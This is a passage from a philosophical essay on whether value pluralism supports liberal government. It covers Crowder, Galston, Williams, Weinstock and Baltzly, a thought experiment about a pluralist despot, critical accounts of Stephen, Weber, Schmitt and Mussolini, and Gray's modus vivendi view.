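It is also uncertain whether liberal societies make room for the most values. Vaughn Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism (And Two Cheers for Classical Liberalism)*, gives the example of a medieval aristocrat whose life went better because of courtly virtues such as chivalry. Someone who tried to live that way in a modern democracy would fail, because that life requires more inequality than the democracy permits. Crowder (2006), in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, accepts that a liberal society cannot have as much solidarity as a socialist one or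 as much tradition as a conservative one. He has to show that liberal societies lose less overall, and the invented scores suggest that this would be difficult.

### Variety within a society and between societies

Five illiberal countries could each cultivate two values deeply, with no value in common, and so realise ten between them. If they all became liberal and each protected the same ten values thinly, the world would contain no more values than before and would lose some depth. Someone who cared only about variety in the world as a whole might therefore prefer the illiberal countries.

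Crowder would object that a girl born in the country of piety and courage gets no benefit from the learning and beauty across the border. He thinks plurality of values matters, rather than plurality of cultures or regimes, because individuals do the choosing and need real access to different goods. For the same reason, he thinks diversity should exist within cultural groups as well as between them. This is an attractive answer, but the reason for preferring the liberal countries is now that each person should be able to choose, which is a different ideal from having as many values as possible.

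Dimova-Cookson does not think values can be separated so neatly from cultures. People practise values as part of ways of life, including traditional and authoritarian ones, and she argues that whole cultures may be incommensurable too. She also fears that calling other people's ways of life inferior leads to shaming and exclusion. Crowder can reply that a liberal country may contain monasteries, so a monk's obedience need not disappear with the medieval state. He cannot say the same of the courtly aristocrat, whose way of life depended on ruling over other people.

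### Williams's argument from truthfulness

Williams also had an argument for liberal society that does not depend on how many values people manage to realise. He thought that knowing about the plurality of values is itself a good, since it is knowledge of a fundamental truth. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. There are many genuine values, and they conflict by their nature.
2. A liberal society expresses this truth better than any other.
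3. It is good for a society to be truthful about values. *(Not part of pluralism.)*
4. There is therefore a reason to prefer a liberal society.

Williams had in mind an opponent who admits that values conflict but thinks life would be easier if people forgot some of them. A government might stop teaching history so that nobody misses the customs it has abolished. Williams would object in the name of honesty or courage, even if this made people calmer. He preferred the word "truthfulness" to "truth" because he did not want to suggest that liberals have simply inspected a list of values more carefully than other people. Piety, loyalty and equality have all played an intelligible part in human lives, and he thought it would now be an evasion to dismiss any of them as a mere mistake.

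This counts against the deep society only if it denies that the other six values are real. Its leaders might say openly that privacy is good and that they have decided to do without it. That would satisfy Williams's concern for truthfulness, though they might find it hard to keep recognising the value of privacy if nobody could practise or defend it. A liberal society can also acknowledge a value without having much of it, as when a museum displays altarpieces to visitors who never pray. Williams himself observed that we may understand a value better through sympathy with a society where it had fewer competitors than it has in ours. Liberals may therefore have learned part of what they know about chivalry from people who were not liberals.

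Pluralists disagree about step 3. Galston denied that truth must be the dominant value and thought that some good ways of life need illusions. Contradictory religions can't all be true, but belief in them may still support real virtues. Weinstock answered that believers care about truth as much as philosophers do and would probably be offended by this defence. Virtues that depend on revelation may also disappear when people lose their faith, and the benefits of an illusion must be weighed against harms such as missionary zeal.

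Weinstock drew a conclusion from this that is awkward for pluralists who defend traditional religious groups. Most people who hold a theory would like others to believe it too. The Amish seem to live as if one ranking of values were correct, so pluralists should think it better, other things being equal, if the Amish changed their minds. This is less threatening than it sounds, because monists would also like pluralists to change their minds, and someone can want to persuade others of the truth and still leave them alone if they are not persuaded.

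### Choosing without a formula

Berlin had tried to derive the value of free choice from the fact that people have to choose. Crowder points out that choices between great goods can be painful and even tragic, so that people might reasonably want fewer of them and give up some liberty to get their wish. His own argument depends on what people need in order to choose well:

1. Basic values conflict, and no general rule ranks them.
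2. People who choose between them therefore cannot rely on a formula such as Bentham's, or rely uncritically on the ranking they inherit from a tradition.
3. To choose well without either, they need judgement, open-mindedness and a willingness to question their own upbringing, which are parts of personal autonomy.
4. The state should help all its citizens to choose well. *(Not part of pluralism.)*
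5. The state should therefore foster personal autonomy.

Crowder directs the second step partly against conservative pluralists such as John Gray, who has sometimes held that only an existing tradition can settle a conflict of values rationally. Crowder agrees that context helps people decide. But a village's custom of always putting family before strangers is a fixed ranking, like a philosopher's rule, and pluralists have the same grounds for doubting both. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks custom is beyond question, but it does not show that people choose badly when they trust custom as they would trust an experienced friend.

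Step 3 is easier to accept for some choices than for others. If careers in law and music really cannot be ranked, a year of reflection will not find the better one, and a woman who simply followed her mother into the orchestra has chosen no worse. Autonomy helps when the particular case does favour one option, as Berlin and Williams thought it often does, or when reflection shows the chooser what she will have to give up. (Psychologists would have to establish whether pluralists are in fact more open-minded.)

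An autocrat could accept the first three steps and conclude that he should develop excellent judgement himself and choose for everyone else. Only step 4 rules this out, because it applies to all citizens. It rests on the belief that people should make the important decisions about their own lives, which monists such as Dworkin also hold. Berlin and Williams thought that a pluralist who let autonomy override other values might start to run into trouble. So the conclusion should be weaker than step 5. The state has a reason to foster autonomy, but it must weigh that reason against others, such as a family's wish to bring up its children in its own faith.

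Weinstock argues for giving autonomy a more special place, on the grounds that nobody can value anything without some capacity for choice. An Amish woman might say that other lives are good but that she has no choice except to live this one. If she means that her upbringing fixed her values as her genes fixed her height, she is probably wrong, since people do convert. She would also be unable to tell whether she lives by a real value or only something she happened to absorb, a distinction pluralists insist on.

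She may mean instead that her upbringing strongly inclines her to these values. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed with some discomfort that he had spent his career defending values close to those of his parents, who were active in the Montreal labour movement. Someone like this will still change her mind given strong enough evidence against her views. Or she may have decided, as Luther perhaps had, to treat her faith as beyond revision. Weinstock thinks she exercises autonomy in either case, even if she never leaves the farm.

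Weinstock anticipates the objection that autonomy in this sense is merely agency. The objection matters for policy because, even if nearly everybody needs such undemanding autonomy, most people already have it, including Amish adults who left school at fourteen. A state that wants to keep Amish children in school longer needs a more demanding ideal, and Weinstock has not shown that people must meet that ideal to value anything.

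### Promoting autonomy or tolerating groups

Liberals disagree about how demanding the ideal should be. Autonomy liberals think a way of life has value for someone only if she has in some sense chosen it. She can freely choose a convent as well as the life of a rebel or an artist. Toleration liberals such as Galston do not require this choice. Both kinds want judges to protect individual rights against majorities. But if a religious community steers its girls away from paid work, autonomy liberals will generally want the state to intervene, whereas toleration liberals will ask whether the girls can leave.

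Crowder sides with the autonomy liberals. He thinks toleration itself depends on autonomy, because members of a strict group can use their right to leave only if they can assess their lives critically and make a hard choice about them.

Galston's own conditions for a meaningful right to leave support this. According to Weinstock, Galston requires that members know of other ways of life, can assess them, are psychologically able to take them up, and have the skills to succeed in at least some of them. Weinstock tests these conditions on a community that brings up girls only to keep house and raise children, and treats any other ambition as a vice. To meet them, the state would have to send the girls to public schools or impose a curriculum on the community's own. He thinks it would even have to teach the girls that the community is wrong about women, and loosen its emotional hold on them.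 A toleration liberal who requires all of this is hard to tell apart from an autonomy liberal, but requiring less neglects the girls.

The choice is probably less stark than Weinstock makes it. A school can teach girls chemistry and bookkeeping, and let them meet women who are doctors, without telling them that their mothers have wasted their lives. Such a school would meet some of Galston's conditions and partly meet the others. Weinstock also asks autonomy liberals to compromise. He follows the philosopher Eamonn Callan in saying that they have valued the ability to revise one's commitments but neglected the ability to keep them. Schools should therefore also teach the value of faithfulness, particularly since advertisers offer young people so many easier satisfactions.

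Crowder thinks promoting diversity and promoting autonomy reinforce each other, but they can conflict. Suppose longer schooling leads most Amish children to leave, and the community dies out after two generations. The children have gained autonomy, but a way of life has disappeared from the country. Crowder can say that no *value* has been lost, because other people still practise piety, simplicity and mutual aid. That may be true, but few of them practise all three together, or as wholeheartedly as the Amish did. A pluralist who cares about how deeply values are practised, as well as how many there are, could regard this as a serious loss and still think the children should have had the longer schooling.

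Weinstock also denies that different groups stand for different values. He imagines an island, Homogenea, whose people share one language and religion but disagree about whether men should wear religious headdress in public, because some give more weight to piety and others to civic life. The legislature bans the headdress in schools, and a court upholds the ban. Over the next century some of the pious form a separate church, and a later court exempts its members from the law. The disagreement about values was there from the start, but the exemption became possible only once there was a distinct group to exempt. After another thousand years, the members may wear the headdress purely out of habit, and they might still deserve their exemption.

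The story shows that a legal exemption for a group need not rest on a difference in values. It shows less about tolerance in general, because Weinstock uses the word mainly for relations between groups. If the first legislature had objected to the headdress but allowed everyone to wear it, that would also have been tolerance, and it would have concerned values from the start. Berger (2015), in *Genuine Value Pluralism and the Foundations of Liberalism*, distinguishes disagreement among citizens from the plurality of values, as Weinstock does, but argues that the disagreement arises against the background of that plurality. That account fits Homogenea's early history better than its distant future. The story is also a bigger problem for Galston, who wants to protect groups, than for Crowder, who never thought a group deserves protection merely for being different.

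### Baltzly's case for a smaller state

Galston and Crowder both hope to accommodate many ways of life, but Baltzly doubts that the states they describe would do so. Neither wants a state that is neutral about what is good, and Crowder openly calls his liberalism perfectionist, meaning that the state may promote certain values because they make people's lives better. Such a state is more likely to interfere in a church or club run on illiberal lines. It also has to decide which values to promote, and Baltzly complains that neither author provides a clear test for telling acceptable ways of life from unacceptable ones.

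Baltzly illustrates the lack of guidance with same-sex marriage. If supporters and opponents both appeal to genuine values, a pluralist can only tell the government that it faces a painful choice. The same happens when parents want schools to teach intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer, and the state wants its own science curriculum. These examples are less of a problem for Crowder than Baltzly supposes, because a pluralist can give reasons for thinking that equal treatment outweighs tradition in the case of marriage. But those reasons have to come from the details of the case, not from the fact that both sides appeal to genuine values.

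Like Wolterstorff, Baltzly doubts that citizens who are monists will accept a government founded on pluralism. Galston answers that philosophers and the public may justify liberalism by different arguments. Baltzly compares this to Plato's "noble lie", a myth that rulers tell to keep a city loyal. The comparison is unfair to a philosopher who openly holds that liberalism has several good justifications, but fairer to one who hides the justification he thinks is true because believers would find it heretical.

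Baltzly's remedy is a classical liberal state, which protects people against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and provides a few public goods. It would stop licensing marriages and give parents vouchers to spend at schools of their choice, so that officials would seldom have to take sides. Crowder, in *The Problem of Value Pluralism*, instead favours redistribution, because an option that people are too poor to take up adds little to the diversity of values in their lives.

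The smaller state also takes sides. Couples who value public recognition of their marriage would lose it, and Baltzly concedes that officials would still have to approve the schools that accept vouchers. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether to approve a school that teaches girls only housekeeping.

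## Can a value pluralist support authoritarian or totalitarian rule?

Galston had to add a presumption of liberty to pluralism before it supported a liberal state, while Crowder added a preference for variety and Williams a concern for truthfulness. A ruler could accept pluralism and reject all three additions. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse describe a philosopher king who is both a pluralist and a despot. If that king's views are consistent, believing in many values does not commit anyone to tolerance.

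### A despot who denies nothing

Suppose a ruler takes power in a poor country after a civil war. He thinks that order, piety, liberty and art are all real goods and that none is a form of another. He also thinks his country can't have much of all four at once, so he chooses order and piety. He bans the opposition parties, closes the theatres, makes printers apply for licences and fines anyone who misses church. When a playwright protests, he tells her that her plays were good and that nothing he can offer will replace them.

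He can agree with everything that pluralists usually believe about values:

| What pluralists believe | What the ruler says |
|---|---|
| There are several basic values | Order, piety, liberty and art are four of them |
| None reduces to another | Art is more than a means to piety, and liberty more than a means to order |
| They have no common unit | I cannot say how many plays a quiet street is worth |
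| No general rule ranks them | In a rich country at peace I would have chosen liberty and art |
| They are objective | Anyone who sees no good in art is mistaken |
| Choosing between them involves loss | The country is poorer without its theatres |

Pluralists who want to disown the ruler will probably say that he has a fixed ranking of values. Whether he does depends, as with the minister who put national survival first, on whether his priorities would change with circumstances. If the country has been calm for ten years and the theatres are still closed, he needs a new reason to keep them closed. If he has none, he was probably a monist in the wider sense all along. But he may reopen them or point to a new danger. Liberals who write free speech into a constitution also give one value priority in cases they have not yet seen. They can justify this by saying that officials judge individual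 cases badly, but the ruler can defend a permanent ban on parties in the same way.

His critics may be able to show that the country could have kept its theatres without going back to war. He would then be wrong about the danger, as the minister was, but not about how many values there are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value pluralism defines it as a view about the structure of morality, and on that definition an authoritarian or totalitarian ruler can consistently be a pluralist. Spicer (2015), in *On Value Pluralism, Its Implications, and the Nature of Philosophy*, complained that most of Talisse's arguments against his work start from premises that respected philosophers dispute, but so do most arguments in philosophy. A pluralist could exclude such a ruler by making tolerance part of the definition of pluralism, but "pluralism leads to tolerance" would then be true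 only by definition.

Berlin thought pluralists could sometimes support coercion. Charles Blattberg's *An Exchange with Professor Sir Isaiah Berlin* contains two letters that Berlin wrote to him in 1996. In the first, Berlin said that a liberal or democratic society can tolerate a group that wants to destroy it only while the group is too weak to be a serious danger. Beyond that point, he wrote, "there is a case for coercion, for censorship". He also thought any tolerable society needs "some central direction" to connect its conflicting groups. Berlin had liberal societies in mind, but the ruler could make much the same argument about a country that only its church holds together.

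### Stephen's defence of compulsion

In the same letter Berlin said he was pleased that Blattberg had called him the father of pluralism, but modestly claimed James Fitzjames Stephen as his "ancestor". Some later writers have gone further and called Stephen the real father. Stephen is a surprising ancestor for a defender of tolerance. He was an English lawyer, later a judge, who had served on the Viceroy's council in India, and his *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) was a book-length attack on Mill.

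Stephen sounded like a pluralist when he wrote about conflict. He thought that people can neither ignore some of their differences nor settle them without a struggle, though one "rather between inconsistent forms of good than between good and evil". He concluded that both sides should fight fairly and without hatred, and that the losers should accept defeat in good part, not that each side should leave the other alone. If Catholics and secularists both want to run the only school in a village, each side can admit that the other is defending something good, but one of them will lose. Stephen thought of parliamentary government itself as a mild form of compulsion, in which people agree to settle disputes by counting votes instead of using violence.

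Stephen held that compulsion is wrong when its aim is bad, when it will not achieve its aim, or when it does too much harm in achieving it. Otherwise he was willing to use it, and he thought the criminal law should punish the grosser vices both because they are wicked and because they injure other people. His test is utilitarian, and he regarded himself as a utilitarian. A follower of Bentham could apply it unchanged, using the amount of pleasure to decide how much harm is too much.

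Stephen doubted, however, that anybody could measure such amounts. He asked who could say whether the poet Shelley had been happier than Lord Eldon, the conservative judge who had refused Shelley custody of his children. Since nobody could, he concluded that legislators who claim to be increasing happiness are spreading their own ideal of how to live, but he did not think this should stop them. He therefore applied a utilitarian test while doubting that happiness could be measured, which puts him closer to the ruler who closed the theatres than to Bentham.

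Stephen is still an imperfect example of a pluralist despot, because he was not a despot in England. In *How to Read James Fitzjames Stephen*, Conti (2021) argues that he belongs among the liberals. According to Conti, Stephen argued for rule by experts more stridently than perhaps any other Victorian, but also insisted that people see public affairs from many perspectives and that these will always conflict. Conti thinks Stephen never explained how the two ideas fit together. The second idea does not by itself make him a value pluralist, because people who share the same values can still have different perspectives.

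Stephen was much less liberal about India. In 1883 he described British rule there as an absolute government founded on conquest, and he thought the British should not be ashamed of it. His career shows that someone can see good on both sides of a conflict and still support authoritarian rule, at least over other people. It is not evidence about totalitarian rule, because he wanted officials in India to keep the peace and enforce the law, and did not expect them to control what Indians believed.

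### Weber's gods and Schmitt's decision

The German sociologist Max Weber described conflicts of value as a war between gods. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, he recalled that the Greeks sacrificed to Aphrodite, then to Apollo, and above all to the gods of their own city. Modern people no longer believe in these gods, but they still have to choose between conflicting demands. The Sermon on the Mount tells a man to turn the other cheek, but by ordinary ideas of dignity he should resist evil so as not to share responsibility for it. Weber thought a scholar can tell him what he would give up with each choice and what else it would commit him to, but not which choice to make.

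Weber did not want a dictatorship. He argued for a powerful parliament and, after the First World War, for a directly elected president. But he also wanted strong leaders. His wife Marianne reported a 1919 conversation in which he told General Ludendorff that in a democracy the people choose a leader they trust, who then tells them to be quiet and obey. If the leader makes mistakes, Weber added, the people can send him to the gallows.

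The philosopher Karl Löwith, who had emigrated after losing his university post under Nazi racial laws, thought that Weber's ideas had helped prepare the way for Hitler. Zeitlin (2020), in *Indirection and the Rhetoric of Tyranny*, describes the article Löwith published in 1964, the centenary of Weber's birth. Löwith charged that Weber had encouraged the idea of a charismatic leader, and that his political ethics had no content because it demanded a firm decision for some ultimate value, no matter which.

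The first charge is about leadership and would apply equally to a monist who admired strong leaders. The second is about Weber's view of values and is partly fair. Weber did demand that politicians take responsibility for the consequences of what they do, which is more than a demand for firmness. But if people cannot use reason to choose between values, they cannot use it to show a young man that he is wrong to serve the nation above everything else. This charge is weaker against pluralists who think that people can reason about particular cases.

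Carl Schmitt, a jurist who had studied with Weber, drew the authoritarian conclusion that Weber had avoided. His books of the 1920s contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Some political conflicts are so deep that no discussion will resolve them.
2. A state will fall apart unless somebody ends these conflicts by a decision.
3. Since reason cannot dictate the decision, its force comes from the authority of whoever makes it.
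4. The state therefore needs a sovereign who can decide without first winning the argument, and who can identify its enemies and exclude them.

A pluralist may well accept the first step, but the fourth does not follow from the other three. A vote or a court judgment also ends a dispute that discussion has failed to resolve, and the losers can try again later. Many disputes don't need a decision. Catholics and Protestants have never agreed about the Mass, but most European states have stopped trying to settle the matter and have survived. Schmitt also needed the belief that a state must be homogeneous, which has nothing to do with how many values there are. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and used this belief to justify excluding Jews from German public life.

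It is doubtful whether Schmitt was a value pluralist. Steizinger points out in *Relativism in the Context of National Socialism* that Schmitt attacked liberal democracy during the Weimar Republic for being relativist. He regarded tolerance as a relativist principle that had weakened political authority, and took the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen as its main representative. After the Second World War, he attacked the whole idea of values.

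### The tyranny of values

The attack came out of a court case about the film director Veit Harlan. In 1940 he had made *Jud Süß*, an antisemitic film. The Propaganda Ministry paid for it, and the authorities showed it to SS officers and concentration camp guards. Courts in Hamburg twice cleared Harlan of crimes against humanity. When Harlan returned to directing, Erich Lüth, the head of the city's press office, called for a boycott of his films. Harlan's producers sued under the civil code, and the Hamburg courts ordered Lüth to stop.

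In January 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in Lüth's favour. It held that West Germany's constitution contained an "objective order of values", centred on human dignity and the free development of each person, and so was not neutral about values. This order applied to every branch of law, so the right to free speech protected Lüth against Harlan's producers as well as against the state.

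Schmitt sided with Harlan. In October 1959 he lectured on the subject at a private seminar organised by his former student Ernst Forsthoff, and then printed 200 copies of the lecture as *The Tyranny of Values*. The title comes from the philosopher Nicolai Hartmann, who had warned that each value tends to make itself the sole tyrant over a person's whole moral outlook. Schmitt's complaint was broader. He claimed that values do not exist as things do but only "hold", and only when someone enforces them. In his words, "Whoever says value, wants to make valid and impose values." He argued that on Weber's theory each individual sets his own values, which leads to a war of all against all that makes Hobbes's state of nature look idyllic. Hartmann and another philosopher, Max Scheler, had tried to escape this war by arranging values in an objective order, but Schmitt thought they had failed because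 even the highest value holds only for somebody.

Enforcing a value gives it public effect, but Schmitt needed to show that enforcement creates the value. If two prisoners become friends in a camp that forbids friendship, nobody enforces the value of their friendship, but it is still good for them. It is also unclear why people who set different values must fight. Two neighbours can disagree about whether Sunday is for prayer or for football without trying to stop each other.

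Zeitlin reads the pamphlet as an indirect defence of Harlan and other former Nazis, including Schmitt himself, who had published anonymous appeals for an amnesty during the 1950s. The pamphlet's last pages provide good evidence for this reading. They discuss a 1920 book in which the jurist Karl Binding and the doctor Alfred Hoche proposed allowing the killing of people they considered "unworthy of life". The Nazis killed such people twenty years later. Schmitt said that both scholars had meant well and that it would be despicable to hold them responsible.

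Schmitt's 1960 pamphlet is therefore poor support for the claim that pluralism leads to dictatorship. Schmitt denied that any value was real, whereas the ruler who closed the theatres says that liberty and art are real goods. The case also fits badly with Berlin's account of history. The judges who protected Lüth's freedom to criticise a Nazi film director appealed to a single objective order of values, which is closer to Dworkin's view than to Berlin's. Schmitt attacked that order by arguing that conflicts of value never end.

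### Mussolini's relativism

Critics of relativism often quote Mussolini's claim that Fascism was relativist, and the quotation is partly genuine. On 22 November 1921 he wrote, in a piece collected in *Cos'è il fascismo*, that if relativism means contempt for fixed categories and for men who think they possess an immortal objective truth, then nothing is more relativist than Fascism. He called the Fascists the relativists "par excellence". His evidence was that they had described themselves at different times as aristocrats and democrats, revolutionaries and reactionaries, and had taken from other parties whatever suited them.

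The most striking sentence in the passage usually quoted from Mussolini is by the philosopher Adriano Tilgher. Tilgher inferred that, since all ideologies are equally fictions, everyone has the right to create his own and impose it with all the energy he has. Mussolini put these words in quotation marks, but an English version that the philosopher Stephen Hicks reproduces from a 1962 book presents them as Mussolini's own. The mistake does not change the meaning much, because Mussolini quoted Tilgher with approval and added that Tilgher must regard Fascism as the highest expression of relativist philosophy.

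Tilgher's inference is a bad one. He himself said that the ancient sceptics had started from the equality of all opinions and decided to stop judging and acting. Kelsen, Schmitt's opponent, argued that people who can't be certain of any absolute truth should let minorities speak and should compromise with them. If the same premise can lead people to withdraw from politics, to compromise or to impose their will, something else must explain the difference. In Tilgher's case it was the belief that life and action matter more than intelligence.

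Pluralists also reject the premise. A pluralist who thinks liberty and piety are real goods, not fictions, can say that an ideology is false if it denies the value of either. Mussolini's position was also not pluralist in practice. He wrote that the Fascists needed only one point of reference, "the nation", and that everything else would take care of itself. A party that judges every question by what is good for the nation has something very like a single supreme value, however often it changes its programme.

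The article does damage another of Berlin's claims. Mussolini cited the Fascists' mockery of socialist and communist promises about the "mysterious future" as one proof of his relativism. Berlin and Herzen distrusted the same promises. Mussolini became prime minister eleven months later and went on to build a dictatorship, so a man can reject the idea of a final harmony, at least in print, and still be dangerous.

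Unlike Mussolini, Nazi writers mostly rejected relativism. Steizinger shows that they treated it as a disease of liberal society and often blamed it on Jews. A popular encyclopaedia of 1942 defined it in those terms, and the party ideologue Alfred Rosenberg said that the "organic truth" of National Socialism had overcome it. The philosopher Bruno Bauch believed in a realm of objective values and compared people who denied it to baboons, tadpoles and pigs. He also believed that humanity consists of many distinct nations, each with its own character that outsiders cannot understand. He was probably not a value pluralist in Berlin's sense, since Berlin thought that people can understand values they do not share. But Bauch's belief in objective values did not keep him from praising the Nazis, so pluralists should not rely too heavily on the difference between their view and relativism.

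### What Berlin said about Romanticism

Berlin knew that monism's opponents could be dangerous too. In *The Roots of Romanticism*, lectures he gave in Washington in 1965, he credited the Romantics of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries with breaking the old belief that every question has one true answer. They thought that people create their ideals instead of discovering them, and that these ideals may be impossible to reconcile. They also admired anyone ready to die for an ideal, whatever it was.

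He thought that Romanticism had unintentionally led to liberalism, toleration and decency, because people who share no single answer have to compromise. But he also described Fascism as an heir of Romanticism. It inherited the idea of an unpredictable will, belonging to one man or a group, that pushes ahead in ways nobody can plan or explain.

The two outcomes seem to come from different parts of Romantic thought. Someone who believes that his neighbour's ideal is real, and conflicts with his own, has some reason to bargain with him, but someone who believes that an ideal is valid because a strong will created it has no reason to respect the ideals of weaker people. Pluralists need only the first belief, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. Berlin sometimes called values human creations himself, and he relied on his idea of a shared human nature to separate the two beliefs.

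He still considered monism dangerous. In his second letter to Blattberg, in April 1996, he wrote that monism "politically for the most part leads to coercion and blood". His alternative was an "uneasy compromise" that always collapses and needs repair. But if rejecting monism helped to produce both toleration and Fascism, his own account of history does not show that giving up monism makes people tolerant.

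### What the ruler has to admit

The ruler who closed the theatres can tell the playwright only that he thought order and piety mattered more in this case, and that she bears the loss. He can't use the excuses that Berlin feared most. He believes that art is a basic good, so he can't tell her that her plays were worthless. He can't tell her that she is really freer now, because he believes that he has taken away some of her liberty to give the country more order. He also can't promise that a perfect society will one day give her everything back.

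This distinguishes pluralism from other views, including some close to it. Blattberg thinks that when goods conflict, people can sometimes rethink what those goods mean, so that the conflict disappears with little or no loss. A dictator could abuse this idea in the way that pluralists feared with Dworkin's definition of liberty, by announcing that liberty, properly understood, requires a licence for every printer. Berlin disagreed with Blattberg and insisted that some values simply clash. A ruler who agrees with Berlin has to describe the licences as a loss of liberty.

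Whether the admission changes what he may do depends on whether he has other reasons for his policies, and he usually has:

| Policy | What a pluralist cannot say | What he can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the theatres | Plays are worthless | Crowds at plays may start riots |
| Fining people who miss church | Piety is the only good | The country needs more piety than it has |
| Jailing a journalist | Prison will set her free | Her articles may restart the war |
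| Making artists declare that art has no value | The declaration is true | Artists who sign it will lose their followers |

The declaration is the hardest policy for him to defend, because he would be forcing people to say something he thinks is false. But he could regard honesty as one good among several and decide that order outweighs it. Pluralism therefore limits how he may justify his policies much more than which policies he may adopt.

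A pluralist ruler may not destroy something good when doing so gains nothing. Suppose that closing the theatres for three months would calm the capital just as well as closing them permanently. A ruler who thinks that plays are worthless has no reason to prefer the shorter closure, but a pluralist does, because he recognises that plays have value. He also has reason to pay the playwright a pension and keep her manuscripts safe. These concessions are small, and a follower of Bentham who counted the audience's pleasure would have to grant most of them too.

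The admission also helps anyone who is still allowed to argue with the ruler. A minister who wants the theatres open does not have to prove that art is valuable, since the ruler already believes it, and can ask at once whether the capital is still dangerous. That question would not persuade a ruler who thought art was a mere distraction from salvation. But the admission helps only if the ruler listens to someone, which pluralism does not require.

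Guilt might also make a pluralist ruler hesitate. Berlin thought that men who order killings with a clear conscience are especially dangerous, and a pluralist who orders them should not have one. This is a claim about psychology, and guilt could have the opposite effect. Weber admired politicians who accept guilt for the sake of their cause, and a ruler who has read him may come to see his own guilt as proof of his seriousness. Heinrich Himmler, speaking to SS generals at Posen in October 1943, praised them for having stayed "decent" while they carried out mass murder. He was not a pluralist and mourned nothing that the victims had lost, but his speech shows that people can admit that a deed is terrible and become prouder of having done it.

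### One doctrine for the whole of life

Totalitarian rule is harder to combine with pluralism than ordinary authoritarian rule. A pluralist ruler who censors newspapers need only believe that order outweighs liberty in that case. To justify controlling chess clubs, choirs and home life as well, the ruler would have to find that the balance of values favoured control every time.

Suppose that life has twenty areas, such as work, music, friendship and worship, and that an honest pluralist in a troubled country has an independent 80 per cent chance of favouring state control in each. The chance that he favours it in all twenty is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1 per cent. Someone who does favour it in all twenty probably started from a fixed ranking of values rather than weighing them separately, which would make him a monist in the wider sense.

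The decisions may not be independent, though. The ruler could argue that conspirators will use any place he leaves alone, so that if he bans the parties they will meet in the chess clubs, and if he bans those they will join the choirs. He could then use one fear to justify control in all twenty areas, without any fixed ranking of values. The argument is consistent, but it depends on the very unlikely claim that conspirators would move into groups such as choirs. It also becomes weaker as the conspirators disappear, whereas totalitarian rulers have usually wanted permanent authority.

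A government whose official doctrine was pluralist would also find it hard to control belief. Schoolchildren would learn that liberty, privacy and art are real goods, that the government has taken most of them away, and that a reasonable person might have chosen differently. The government could teach this without contradicting itself, but it would give people strong reasons to want another government. It could more easily punish them for acting on those reasons than tell them that the reasons were bad.

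The ruler might instead keep his pluralism to himself and teach everyone else that order and piety are all that matter. Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, in *The Brothers Karamazov*, is roughly such a ruler. He knows that he has taken people's freedom in exchange for bread and peace of mind, and he hides the truth from them for what he thinks is their own good. Pluralism does not make such a ruler impossible, and his subjects could not know what he believed. But his government would rest on a monist doctrine, as Berlin would have expected, even though he did not believe it.

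Totalitarian movements have not needed complete unity of doctrine. Steizinger writes that the Nazis had no single compulsory system of ideas. Everyone had to accept that race was fundamental, but the leaders disagreed about what race was. Richard Walther Darré treated it as biological, while Rosenberg gave it a metaphysical meaning. Steizinger thinks that a political ideology works best as this kind of "controlled plurality". In 1920 Mussolini said that Fascism had a history but no doctrine yet, and would work one out when it had time.

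However, Darré and Rosenberg could argue about what race meant because neither questioned that race came first, so their disagreement was not a plurality of values. Mussolini boasted of having no programme, but he wrote in another essay that the hierarchies of a state must all converge on one purpose. A pluralist can accept a common purpose for an army or a fire brigade. If he accepts one for the whole of life, and lets nothing else ever outweigh it, he has given up the belief that no general rule ranks the basic values. A general who bans parties and newspapers but takes no interest in how people pray or what they sing can still believe this.

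## Does pluralism undercut the claim that liberal government is best everywhere?

A military ruler who bans political parties and newspapers but leaves worship and private life alone can consistently be a pluralist. Many liberals would still consider his government less legitimate than one that people can vote out. John Gray thinks that pluralism gives them no general ground for this judgment. He considers liberal government one acceptable way of settling conflicts of value, with no claim to be the best for everybody.

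### Gray's argument

Gray (1998), in *Onde os pluralistas e os liberais se separam* ("Where Pluralists and Liberals Part Company"), argues roughly as follows:

1. There are many basic goods, they conflict, and no ranking of them could win the agreement of all reasonable people.
2. Liberal institutions settle these conflicts in one particular way, by giving special protection to goods such as personal choice.
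3. Reasonable people elsewhere may settle the same conflicts differently without making a mistake.
4. A liberal system is therefore not the most legitimate one for all humanity, though it may be the best for a particular country.

Some liberals have tried to avoid the second step. The American philosopher John Rawls hoped that a list of basic liberties would let people with different values live together without the state taking sides between them. Gray answers that the liberties conflict too. Catholic, Muslim and Orthodox Jewish schools may claim freedom of association when they refuse to employ gay teachers, while the teachers claim freedom from discrimination. Judging which arrangement gives people the most liberty requires deciding how much each liberty matters, and that depends on a view of what makes a life go well.

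That seems right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Gray's. Bacon (2010), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, repeats Gray's example that several European countries have laws against racist speech, while American judges regularly strike such laws down. Perhaps neither side is mistaken. But Germans and Americans can both criticise their governments and remove them, so the example shows only that there is more than one good liberal constitution.

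Gray has a different argument for non-liberal governments. Suppose one country censors its press but feeds everyone, while another has a free press and a badly fed minority. Gray thinks it may be impossible to say which is better. A pluralist can accept this, since each country does better on one basic good. But a third country with a free press and no hunger would be better than either, judged on these two goods alone. A defender of censorship would have to show that it helps to feed people, and the economist Amartya Sen argued nearly the opposite, that a free press and elections push governments to prevent famine. A conflict between political freedom and another basic good is more convincing where an election might restart a civil war.

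Polanowska-Sygulska (2019), in *The Value-Pluralism and Liberalism Problem Revisited*, thinks that Gray shows only that pluralism does not imply liberalism. This is not enough to make the two "rival doctrines", as he calls them. They are rivals only if liberals have to claim universal authority. Gray believes that liberal regimes partly depend on this claim, and some do. But Joseph Raz, who is both a pluralist and a liberal, does not claim that liberal institutions suit every society, so a liberal does not have to make the claim. In an interview that Polanowska-Sygulska quotes, Gray also admits that a Nazi could accept a long list of values and give nearly all the weight to two of them. If such a Nazi can be a pluralist, it would be odd if a liberal could not.

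### A negotiated peace

Gray's alternative is *modus vivendi*, meaning terms on which people who disagree can live together. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he says that people with different ways of life need common institutions to do so, but not common values. Two merchants can rely on the same court to enforce a contract even if each condemns the other's religion.

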